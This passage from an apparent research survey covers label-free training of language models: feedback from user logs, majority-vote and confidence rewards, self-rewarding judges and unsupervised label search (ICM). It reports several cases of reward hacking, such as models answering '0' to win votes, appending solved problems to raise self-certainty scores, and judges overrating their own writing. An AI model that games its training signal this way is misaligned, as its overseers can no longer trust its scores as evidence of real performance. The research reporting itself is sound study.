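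New topics cause the hindsight policy less trouble. In one conversation that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then for 27 × 4. The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so training would hardly have changed the model. In some other conversations, the scores were slightly positive, particularly for tokens the model had been unsure about. A change of subject can therefore act as weak approval, and the effect could add up because new requests are so common. Methods that classify messages first can misclassify them. Mixtral, for example, marked "Can I make you on my own computer?" as a request for clarification, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues had read it as a new question.

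### Filtering noisy logs

A trainer could try to remove misleading feedback before using it, but a mistaken correction and a valuable one can look alike to the model being trained. Both contradict what it would have said. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call this the signal-or-noise dilemma and argue that a system relying only on itself cannot resolve it. Their method, UNO, treats feedback differently depending on how surprising it is:

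1. The model turns each user's feedback into short rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, one rule might be to write in plain language. UNO discards conversations that yield no rules.
2. The model rewrites its original answer to fit the rules, which gives a pair for training.
3. A standard clustering program groups conversations with similar requests and similar rules.
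4. For each request, the model predicts the rules without seeing the feedback. A second model measures how far these predictions are from the real rules, and the average distance in a group is its "cognitive gap".
5. Where the gap is small, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on the pairs. It keeps the adapter only if a judge with access to the rules prefers the new answers often enough.
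6. Where the gap is large, or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic suggests changes to a draft, and the unchanged model revises it.

A new request goes to the nearest group, or to the unchanged model if no group is close.

The reason for trusting small gaps is that sensible feedback should often be close to what the model would predict, while random noise seldom should be. Wang and colleagues express this as a limit on the share of noise among feedback whose gap $g$ is below a threshold $\tau$:

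$$P(\text{noise} \mid g \leq \tau) \leq \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of feedback that is good, and $\rho$ is how many times more likely good feedback is to fall below the threshold than noise is. If half the feedback is good and $\rho$ is 9, at most 18% of the selected feedback is noise. But Wang and colleagues assume $\rho$ is large instead of measuring it. The assumption is least convincing for mistakes that users and the model share, since the model would predict those corrections too.

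A drawback of UNO's filter is that it keeps the most informative corrections, the ones the model would not have predicted, out of the adapters that generate answers directly. Those corrections can still influence an answer through the critic, but this requires extra computation for each request.

On a benchmark with simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's scores on all four groups of tasks, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Training a single model on the same pairs with direct preference optimization lowered two of the four scores, by 4.0 and 1.8 points, so the rewriting alone was not enough. Wang and colleagues also tested UNO on real conversations from a subset of WildChat, where it beat the alternatives they tried. That test used a reward model as the judge. The answers users had complained about came from other models, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments.

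## Agreement and confidence as substitutes for the answer

When the trainer has only the prompt, the reward has to come from the model's own outputs and probabilities, which researchers call an intrinsic reward. Most intrinsic rewards measure either how much the model's answers agree with each other or how confident the model is in each answer.

### Self-consistency

Voting among a model's answers began as a way to get better answers without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write many rationales for the same question and returned the final answer that appeared most often. They called this self-consistency. If the $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the chosen answer is:

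$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

They hypothesized that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to end in the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With PaLM 540B, a large Google model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single answer to 74.4% for a vote over 40 answers. Researchers usually call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer.

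If a trainer treats the most common answer as correct, that answer serves as a pseudo-label. The majority-vote reward is then 1 for every response that ends in it and 0 for the rest.

### Two questions with 16 samples each

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a family that orders a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar main courses, then tips 20% of the total. The right answer for what they spend is 108 dollars. In a second, invented question, a shop cuts the price of a 200-dollar coat by 20% and then raises the new price by 20%. The right answer for the final price is 192 dollars, because the rise applies to the lower price, but 200 is a tempting mistake.

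The table shows how 16 samples for each question might turn out. Training uses the score in the last column, which is each reward minus the average of the other 15.

| Question | Final answer | Samples | Majority-vote reward | Reward from an answer key | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 108 (right) | 9 | 1 | 1 | +0.47 |
| Restaurant | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Restaurant | 106 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
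| Restaurant | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Coat | 200 | 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Coat | 192 (right) | 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.47 |
| Coat | 160 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Coat | 240 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |

For the restaurant, all 16 rewards match what an answer key would give. For the coat, 12 of the 16 are wrong, because seven wrong solutions earn a reward and five right ones don't. Training therefore makes the wrong answer, 200, more likely and the right answer, 192, less likely.

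A vote can pick a wrong answer by chance if the trainer takes too few samples, or because the model favours that answer. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 55% of the time. A vote over 15 samples will then pick the wrong answer about 35% of the time, and a vote over 65 samples about 21% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 45% of the time, the vote will be wrong more often as the trainer takes more samples.

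Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the trainer generally can't detect this second kind of error without outside information. Their method makes training more cautious on questions where a different set of samples could easily have changed the result. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it only deals with the effects of chance.

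### Fine-tuning on the winning answers

Huang and colleagues were the first to show at large scale that a model can learn from majority votes among its own answers. They took the training questions from six sets of reasoning problems, without the answers, and had PaLM 540B write 32 rationales for each question. They kept every rationale that ended in the most common answer, instead of checking against an answer key as STaR does, and fine-tuned the model on those rationales.

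The method gives less weight to questions whose rationales agree less, even though it has no confidence threshold. If 30 of 32 rationales agree, the question contributes 30 training examples, and if 10 agree, it contributes 10. On GSM8K, answers with a larger share of the vote were more often right, so wrong answers contributed relatively few examples.

After training, voting accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Single-answer accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, so one answer from the trained model was nearly as accurate as a vote among the original model's answers. Voting accuracy improved on all six sets, by 1.1 to 7.7 percentage points.

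Huang and colleagues also took a model trained on all six sets and tested it on six other tasks, and it improved on every one. The largest gains, of about 10 points, were on tasks that resembled the training questions. On the three tasks that differed most from them, the gains were between 1.0 and 3.2 points.

Most of the benefit came from the rationales. Huang and colleagues normally trained on each rationale both in full and as a bare final answer. When they trained on the bare answers alone, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose to only 61.6%, a gain less than a third as large as the gain from training on both.

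The process did use some outside information, because people had written the questions and the worked examples in the prompts. When the model wrote its own training questions, based on 10 real ones, single-answer accuracy reached 66.2%.

Training also seems to have made the model's answers less varied. Voting worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.7 before training and 1.2 afterwards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to lower entropy in the model's output.

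### Voting again at every step

Huang and colleagues collected their votes once, from the original model. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, repeats the vote as the model changes:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The trainer keeps 32 of the responses and gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
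4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model produces the next set of votes.

"Test-time" means the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Accuracy before → after TTRL (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
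| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These models are small and dated, but the gains in mathematics are large. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better with single answers than it had with a vote over 64 samples before training. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes improve along with the model. Training on one set of questions also raised the model's accuracy on the others.

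Some of the gain probably has little to do with reasoning. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Before training, it got only 25.9% of the easiest problems right, compared with 36.3% at the middle level, so difficulty can't have been the main obstacle. After training, it got 71.2% of the easiest problems right, and its answers were 73% shorter. It may largely have learned to cut unnecessary text and state its answer.

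*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.4% on MATH-500, the same as the base model after TTRL. But the official version scored only 14.3% on AIME 2024, so better instruction following is unlikely to explain the base model's rise to 40.2% with TTRL. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

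Zuo and colleagues were surprised that TTRL worked on AIME. At the start of training, the vote picked the right answer for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. They call this a "lucky hit". If the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the pseudo-label (the answer picked by the vote) and get a reward of 0, which is correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong.

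The 92% is less impressive than it looks. If a model gets about 13% of its answers right, giving every response a reward of 0 would be about 87% accurate and teach the model nothing. When a problem's pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. Suppose that 3 of 16 samples share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other 12 are wrong in different ways. Twelve of the 16 rewards are correct, but the three responses that share an answer each get a training score of +0.87, and every other response, including the right one, gets −0.20.

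A model could also win every vote without solving anything, for example by answering "0" to every mathematics problem (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*). Several researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a pseudo-label only if the agreement is strong, and also marks some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards every answer except the most common one, even though a less common answer may be right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds outside information by checking the votes with tools.

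The vote can also help choose the questions. In *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model starts from 500 mathematics problems without answers, writes new ones in the same style, and trains on its own votes. It discards new problems on which its answers agree too much or too little, because it learns little from either. Without this filter, the model learned to exploit the reward.

One round of SeRL raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.6% to 48.6%, and three rounds raised it to 52.6%. Training instead on 7,500 problems with an answer key raised it to 49.7%. Fang and colleagues describe SeRL as matching or beating training with answers, but they ran the training with answers for only one round.

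### Rewards from confidence

The trainer can compute a confidence reward for a single response, without a vote. In the formulas below, the response has $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At position $t$, $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and $p_t(y_t)$ is the probability of the token it wrote. $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared all four rewards in training in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*.

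| Reward | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \Vert p_t)$ | Ruling out most of the vocabulary at each step |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | Steps with one clear next token, including repetition |
| Sequence-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Text made of probable tokens, including repetition |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Short responses |

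Sequence probability favours short responses because every extra token lowers the total. Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty but rewards repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict it almost perfectly, so repeating it raises the average. In training, He and colleagues found that sequence probability led to overly brief answers and the two entropy rewards led to repetitive ones.

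Self-certainty and token-level entropy can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of four tokens assigns them probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% in one case, and 49%, 49%, 1% and 1% in another. The entropies are 0.59 and 0.79, so a reward for low entropy is higher in the first case, where one token is far more likely than the rest. The self-certainty scores are 0.90 and 1.27, so a reward for self-certainty is higher in the second, where two tokens are equally likely and the other two are almost ruled out.

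INTUITOR, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses self-certainty as the reward. It samples several responses to each question and uses GRPO to make those with higher self-certainty more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same 7,500 mathematics problems with three different rewards. The last two columns show results on coding tests, which were not part of this training.

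| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Reward from correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Reward from voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Reward from self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, voting did about as well as the answer key, and self-certainty scored two or three points lower. In coding, self-certainty did best. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because it rewards the whole response instead of only the final answer, and the trained model did write longer reasoning. As with TTRL, part of the gain came from more orderly output. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

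The trainer also has to decide which version of the model computes the score. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. Scores from the current model prevented this in their runs, although later work found that such training also breaks down if it goes on long enough.

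Prabhudesai and colleagues developed RENT, a method that bases its reward on token-level entropy, and compared it with other rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over five tests, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 57.7% with RENT, 55.9% with voting and 55.5% with self-certainty. Without the 30 AIME problems, voting was slightly ahead of RENT.

When each response instead received a random reward of 0 or 1, the average still rose to 52.8%. A reward for putting the answer in the right format did equally well. About a third of RENT's gain may therefore have come from something other than its measure of confidence. As in TTRL, the models trained on the test questions for every benchmark except GSM8K.

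### Calibrated confidence and mere confidence

Any of these formulas can give a high score to a wrong answer. Confidence is calibrated only if it matches how often the model is right. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a response's probability or entropy as the chance that it is correct.

With PaLM 540B on GSM8K, an answer's share of the vote was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, but the model's probabilities for whole solutions were a poor guide. Wang, Wei and colleagues got 74.1% accuracy when they weighted each vote by the solution's length-adjusted probability and 74.4% when they simply counted votes. The model had given right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability.

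GRPO compares responses to the same question, so when confidence is the reward, training depends more on how confidence ranks the responses than on how well calibrated it is. Suppose half of the responses to a question are right. A model with 50% confidence in every response is perfectly calibrated, but it learns nothing because all the rewards are equal. A model with 95% confidence in the right responses and 90% in the wrong ones is badly overconfident, but it still ranks every right response above every wrong one.

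Yang and colleagues give two conditions for entropy rewards to be informative. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the kind of question being asked. Zhao and colleagues found that INTUITOR improved this correlation on MATH-500. The trained model was more confident in all its answers, but its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than that of a model trained with the answer key. The reward doesn't ensure this improvement because, like Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy penalty, it doesn't depend on the right answer.

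### Where there is nothing to vote on

Voting works only when a program can extract and compare final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues limited self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of answers, and Prabhudesai and colleagues note that voting can't handle long free-form responses. Such responses make up much of real conversation, including most of the writing help that WildChat users often asked for.

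Majority voting can't pick a winner among 16 wedding toasts that are all different, because each gets one vote. The same is true of 16 correct sorting functions that are written differently. For advice, a trainer could still hold a vote by extracting a verdict, such as yes or no, from each reply. But if a user asks whether to leave a job and 11 of 16 replies are yes, the vote only measures the model's most common opinion. Rewarding those 11 would make the model answer yes more often to anyone who asks, although the right advice depends on the person.

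Confidence rewards can be computed for any text, which Prabhudesai and colleagues count as an advantage over voting. But their experiments all used questions with definite answers. In a toast or a letter of condolence, low entropy means predictable wording, so the reward would probably favour stock phrases. The best evidence for wider use is that training on mathematics problems with INTUITOR raised Qwen2.5-3B's AlpacaEval score from 3.7 to 7.1. Training on the same problems with an answer key raised it to 6.9, so most of that gain may reflect a base model learning to respond to chat prompts.

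### Grouping by meaning and rephrasing the question

One way to extend voting is to count meanings instead of identical answers. He and colleagues describe a method called EMPO, which sorts the $G$ responses to a prompt into clusters with the same meaning. If $C(y)$ is the cluster that contains response $y$, the reward is:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

If a user asks why a loaf of bread didn't rise, 8 of 16 replies might blame old yeast, 5 a cold kitchen and 3 too much salt. Each reply's reward would be the share of replies that give the same answer, so 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Less common answers get some reward, unlike in a majority vote, but the most common answer still gets the most. In the coat example, the answer 200 would get 0.44 and 192 would get 0.31.

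Some program also has to decide which replies mean the same thing, which is hard when a reply makes several points. With the sorting function, a trainer could run all 16 versions on the same inputs and group them by what they return. But if 11 of them crash on an empty list, those 11 form the largest group and get the highest reward.

Another method, Co-Reward, has the model answer a rephrased version of the question as well. In He and colleagues' summary, a response earns one point for matching the most common answer to the original question and another for matching the most common answer to the rephrased one. The coat question could become: "A coat costs 200 dollars. Its price falls to four fifths of that, then rises to six fifths of the reduced price." With this wording, most samples might reach 192. Answers of 200 and 192 to the original question would then earn one point each, so training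 would no longer favour the mistake. If the model made the same mistake with both wordings, 200 would earn two points and 192 none.

Comparing a model's answers to two phrasings of a question can expose errors that depend on wording, but not errors the model makes with either phrasing. The comparison also works only if both versions have the same correct answer, so it doesn't help with open-ended requests such as writing a wedding toast.

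Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for agreement between a solution's steps and its final answer. Their method, CoVo, computes how probable each of the sampled final answers is after each step of a solution. A solution scores well if its own answer is the most probable after most steps, and if other answers are more probable only early in the solution. A separate bonus for less predictable steps is meant to keep the solutions varied.

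Zhang and colleagues found that correct solutions usually settle on their answer earlier than incorrect ones. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, CoVo, which relies on this pattern, reached 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with an answer key. A model that consistently uses the same wrong method with high confidence would also settle early. CoVo also still requires solutions to have a final answer.

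## The model's own judgement as the label

A trainer can't use a majority vote to choose among sixteen different wedding toasts, but can ask the model to rate each one and train on the ratings. This requires few resources and works for any kind of text. It helps only if the model is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, a difference that researchers call the generation-verification gap. A less direct approach is to search for a way to label a whole collection of examples so that the model can predict each label from the others.

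### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a single model both write and grade. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand human-made examples, some of good answers and some of how to grade an answer. Then they repeated these steps:

1. A fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
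3. The same model grades every answer out of five against a short list of criteria. It does this several times, and the trainer averages the grades.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades form a pair.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the higher-graded answer. The updated model does the writing and grading in the next round.

If four toasts get grades of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0, the model learns to prefer the first to the last, and the other two aren't used in training.

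After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its grades agreed slightly more often with human rankings. Its answers had also more than doubled in length, and the language model that judges AlpacaEval tends to favour long answers. The model is now obsolete, and two rounds are too few to show much about what would happen after ten. But the experiment established the basic method and showed that a model's grading can improve along with its writing.

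### Training the judge on its own rationales

A judge can also learn from its own reasoning, much as a STaR model does. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a request with two responses, had it write a rationale and a verdict, and checked the verdict against a preference label. In one version of the training, they fine-tuned the judge on the rationales that led to the right verdict. In another, they used direct preference optimization to train it to favour those rationales over ones that led to the wrong verdict.

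Fine-tuning on the successes alone didn't improve the judge, which picked the better response in 67.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 67.8% before training. The version that also learned from failures reached 73.9%, about the same as a conventional reward model. Lucky guesses may partly explain why the successes alone didn't help. If all of the untrained judge's mistakes came from guessing between two options, it would also have guessed right on about 32% of pairs, and almost half of the rationales that passed the filter would be useless for training.

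The advantage of written reasoning was clearer on unfamiliar material. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better response is known, the judge trained on successes and failures scored 81.9%, against 77.8% for the untrained judge and 78.9% for one trained to give verdicts without reasoning. In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. The untrained judge preferred a reply that listed three because it was more detailed, while the trained judge chose "Dolphin and shark."

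Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on rationales written with the correct verdict already known. It matched their best judge on pairs like those in its training data but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They suspect that these rationales were too different from what the judge would write without knowing the verdict, which was also a concern about rationalization in STaR.

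This training needs outside labels. Mahan and colleagues present theirs as human preferences, but the labels in UltraFeedback, their main dataset, came from GPT-4, so their judge was trained partly on a stronger model's ratings.

### Replacing the preference labels with the judge's own votes

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, tried to remove the outside labels. Their judge reads each pair eight times per round. A verdict $y_j$ is −1 if it favours the first response and +1 if it favours the second. The pseudo-label for round $n$ combines the current verdicts with the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds:

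$$\hat{y}^{(n)} = \text{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat{y}^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour the first response (−1) and three favour the second (+1), for an average of −0.25. If two of the three earlier pseudo-labels favoured the second response, their average is +0.33. The sum is positive, so the pseudo-label is the second response, even though most current verdicts favour the first. The three verdicts that match the pseudo-label receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive −1. If the two averages sum to zero, no verdict receives a reward. A matching verdict can receive a further 0.1 if its written critique is among those most similar to the rest.

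| Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with gold labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with majority votes | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Much of the gain came from the memory of earlier rounds. The larger judge averaged 70.4% without it, slightly below the untrained model. When training included the memory, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% over 320 steps. When Liang and colleagues replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one based on the model's confidence in the tokens it generated, the smaller judge's average on two of the benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 65.4%. They suggest that training exploited this reward by favouring wrong tokens that the model was overconfident about.

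Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used gold labels to choose the training pairs. They discarded every pair on which the untrained judge agreed with the gold label all eight times. A trainer without labels couldn't do this, because they couldn't tell whether eight identical verdicts were right or wrong. The comparison with gold-label training is still interesting, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well on a raw log.

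Both papers test how well a judge picks the better of two responses, but neither uses its judge to train a chatbot. A chatbot trained that way could learn to exploit errors in the judge that these benchmarks don't reveal.

### When a model prefers its own writing

A judge that grades its own work may be too generous. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and a score from outside:

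$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(s_i^{\text{self}} - s_i^{\text{outside}}\right)$$

In tests on translation, writing under constraints and mathematical reasoning, six models all overrated their own outputs. When the models repeatedly revised their answers using their own feedback, the text became more fluent but the bias grew. The bias was smaller in larger models, and accurate outside feedback also reduced it.

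A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. This is a fair objection to studies that only count how often a model chooses its own work, but it is weaker here because the outside score already accounts for quality.

Another reply is that self-rewarding training compares a model's answers only with each other. If the judge adds half a point to everything it writes, the toasts scored 4.3 and 2.0 become 4.8 and 2.5, and the training pair stays the same. The harm comes from overrating some answers more than others. If the judge overrates stock phrases that it also tends to write, the toast with the most stock phrases gets the top grade, and training makes such phrases more common.

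A trainer could use a different model as the judge, but two models trained on similar text may share the same weakness. A judge may also favour whichever response comes first. Swapping the order exposes this bias, but no comparable test exists for a preference that affects every verdict in the same way. To account for order, Liang and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. By this standard, ConsistRM raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench from 69.7% to 74.2%, while training with gold labels raised it to 71.4%.

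### Choosing labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) assume that a pretrained model has already learned concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that training only needs to bring them out. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model.

Suppose $D$ is a set of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, such as "True" or "False". ICM first measures how well the model can predict each label when its prompt shows all the other examples with their labels:

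$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

This sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. Giving every example the same label is also a very predictable pattern, so ICM adds simple rules of logic. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be correct, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. With $\mathcal{I}(D)$ for the number of violations, the score is:

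$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with two claims and their reverses: that lying is more harmless than honesty, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code. The probabilities in the table are invented, and $\alpha$ is 50, the researchers' starting value. The formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order.

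| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label given the others | $\alpha\,\mathcal{P}$ | Violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| All True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the first two rows are equally consistent, since reversing every label in a consistent set keeps it consistent. Only the model's existing idea of harmlessness favours the first row. The labels in the last row contradict each other, yet that row has the best score because the penalty for violations is small compared with the reward for predictability. Maximising the score also left many contradictions in practice, so Wen and colleagues had the search fix them directly.

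### How the search works

With 2,000 examples and two possible labels for each, there are far too many combinations to try. ICM builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give random labels to eight examples and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, usually an unlabelled one that the rules connect to a labelled one. The search sometimes returns to labelled examples, so it can correct early mistakes.
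3. Show the model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts another, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
5. Accept the change if the total score has risen by $\Delta > 0$. If it has fallen, accept the change with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.
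6. Return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling too soon on a poor set of labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. On average, the search needed two to four steps per example.

Accuracy fell only moderately when all eight initial labels were wrong. Starting with a guess for every example was worse, because the search often got stuck.

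### Comparisons with gold and human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks, using pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no post-training. In TruthfulQA, the model has to recognise true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In their version of GSM8K, it has to recognise correct solutions. In Alpaca, it has to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In the fourth task, it has to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The last column gives results for contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier method that searches inside the network for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

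| Accuracy (%) | Outside labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM scored within about a point of training on gold labels on three tasks and beat training on human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. Alpaca's human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while its test answers came from a majority of four, so ICM was compared against noisy training labels. On the blog posts, hired annotators were right only 60% of the time. If a model knows more about a subject than its annotators do, training on their labels can limit its performance.

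These results surprised the researchers, who checked for leaks by deleting the true labels from the files and rerunning the search. One of them also reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

Wen and colleagues also flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on ICM's labels did substantially better than models trained on these. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. Such labels are easier to learn from, but for the same reason, ICM's mistakes are likely to be ones the model was already inclined to make.

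Removing the rules of logic made results moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search without them almost always ended with the same label on every example.

### An assistant trained on ICM labels

Wen and colleagues tested the method on a commercial model, the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant that trains the model on part of the labelled set, has it relabel the rest, and repeats. If labels conflict, the variant keeps the one in which the model is most confident. This variant resembles the self-training loop that researchers had long used for classifiers.

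They labelled 5,000 comparisons of replies in this way, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels. The two assistants did about equally well on average, but the ICM assistant was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

The scores came from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so "equally well" means as judged by another model. In a direct test of the two reward models, with 5,000 examples each, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It did clearly better on two difficult sets where most of the others were near chance. ICM scored 6 points higher when the human-trained model had only 512 labels, so a trainer with very few labels has more reason to use ICM than one with thousands.

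### When coherent labels are not the right ones

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM had to fail. They imagined a user who loves the sun and, in every pair of poems, prefers the one that mentions it. They told the model only to judge which poem is better, and ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the examples could reveal this user's taste, even if ICM's labels were coherent. The same problem arises with a request for a wedding toast when the couple's preferences are unusual.

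The poems test a preference that the model had no way of knowing. It is more worrying when the model knows the truth but another pattern in the data stands out more. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this case and two other conditions that standard benchmarks leave out.

They did not run ICM. The closest method they tried was bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples, then labels again with those labels in its prompt, and so on. Earlier work had found that these labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce. They also tested several linear probes, including CCS, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained another probe on easy labelled examples, statements about which of two numbers is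 larger, in the hope that it would also work on hard ones.

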